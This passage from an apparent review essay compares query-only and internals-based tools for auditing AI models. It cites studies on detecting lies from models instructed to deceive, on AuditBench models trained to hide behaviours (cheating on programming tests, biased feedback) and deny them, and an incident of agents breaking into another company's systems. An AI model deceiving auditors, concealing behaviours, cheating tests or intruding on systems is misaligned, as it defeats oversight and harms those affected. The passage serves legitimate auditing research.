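Losing portability matters less when only one kind of access is enough to answer the question. Several recent studies have tested the same auditing task with and without access to a model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors for three tasks, varying each auditor's access from the audited model's final output to its hidden layers.

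In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, and the classifier's outputs were nearly sufficient. Adding queries reduced the estimate's error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, while adding hidden layers reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the outputs, so an auditor with enough queries can measure it directly.

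The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the predicted class had an AUC of 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and so contains more information about which input the model really processed. The developer in this test handed over the true activations for the substituted input, and one who also forged the activations would be harder to catch.

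The third task was to detect lies by four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters each, that had been instructed to deceive. Access to the last hidden layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with the last hidden layer and 100 labelled conversations reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 reached by one with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers.

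This advantage was mostly limited to the kind of lie in the training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others. When models under pressure chose an answer they wouldn't otherwise give, the AUC for Llama and Mistral was close to 0.5, and results were worse with access to hidden layers than with log-probabilities alone. The auditors may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which is also a weakness of Nyoma's deception probes.

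Queries could also help with this task in a way that Goyal and colleagues didn't test. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. An auditor could often expose the lie by repeating the question without those instructions and comparing the two answers. This would take at least one extra query per reply, and it would fail if the model lied both times.

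For small models of tabular data, access to the weights made almost no difference. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a calculator and neural networks trained on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. One network underestimated the risk of death for women farmers over 65 because some of their deaths were missing from its training data. Astra found this group in all three runs with the weights and in all three with predictions alone. It also recovered planted relationships equally well with or without the weights, in networks with up to 38,401 weights.

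Astra did need the weights to repair the faulty network. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the group's log-odds of death by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. It raised them by about 1.5 but also shifted other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average. These networks had at most 20 inputs, so an auditor could explore them thoroughly with queries, which is impossible for all the texts a language model might receive.

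Even for language models, though, the best auditing tools so far have often worked without internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and received extra training not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version with different tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the most successful tool, which used a helper model to write varied passages for the tested version to continue.

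Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some targets. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest versions, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On versions with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Part of the problem was how the investigator used the evidence. On a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

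The tools in this comparison differed in more than their access to internals. Without the helper model, the three query tools did no better than ordinary chat (34.5–35.0%), so their lead came from a better search for revealing prompts. Several of the tools that used internals read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, and a wider search might have helped them too. Some of the query tools also require more control than a normal chat service allows, such as writing the beginning of the model's reply.

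In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to conceal something they knew. Query methods did best in every setting, but methods that used internals still beat simple baselines.

Outside auditors may not get to choose between these options. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers couldn't even query the main model involved.

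### Will model-agnostic tools outlast changes of architecture?

Another argument for model-agnostic tools is that they would still work if a new architecture replaced the transformer. They need only inputs and outputs and assume nothing about what happens in between, whereas tools designed for residual streams and attention heads may become useless. This extends the 2016 case for black-box explanation, which included the freedom to change models, to models that don't exist yet.

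Critics reply that two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and that those reasons determine what each will do on inputs nobody has tried. For example, one model might answer an auditor truthfully because it always does, and another only because it has recognised a test. If both give the same answers throughout the audit, the auditor can't tell them apart by their behaviour.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) provides good evidence that query-based tools are portable. Astra used the same query-only procedure on logistic regressions, boosted trees, neural networks and explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each feature. All the models predicted outcomes for real stroke patients, and 24 had a planted flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72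 runs, with a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls per run. A probe could not have been used on all these models, because only the neural networks have hidden layers. For the two neural networks without a planted flaw, also giving Astra the weights barely improved its description. Its simplified copies of these models had an average R² (the share of variation they reproduced) of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without.

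The results still depended on the kind of model. Astra's simplified copies had an average R² of 0.995 for the logistic regressions but 0.941 for the neural networks. It reported 1.5 problems per run for the logistic regressions and 22.5 for the explainable boosting machines, whose predictions change in small steps. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test. Most of those that failed were real but minor, and 15% of all the checked reports described something that wasn't in the model. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script written for those three found all 24.

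The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that methods based on internals can't be carried to new architectures. Researchers have repeated probing and steering on recurrent models and mixture-of-experts models, although reading a recurrent state took more than refitting. When the architecture changes, they mainly lose the fitted probe. Query tools for language models also rely on assumptions about the model. Writing the start of the model's reply works only if the model continues text from left to right, and the most successful tool in AuditBench gave much smaller gains on models trained on example conversations than on those trained on documents.

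The reply from underdetermination is correct in principle, and it can matter in practice, since the predicted class alone gave the auditor no information in the task of catching substituted responses. But access to internals doesn't guarantee that a tool will find the mechanism. One of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary queries can easily miss this kind of conditional behaviour, yet none of the tools that used activations helped the investigator find it, while a query tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation did. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the versions with weaker concealment training.
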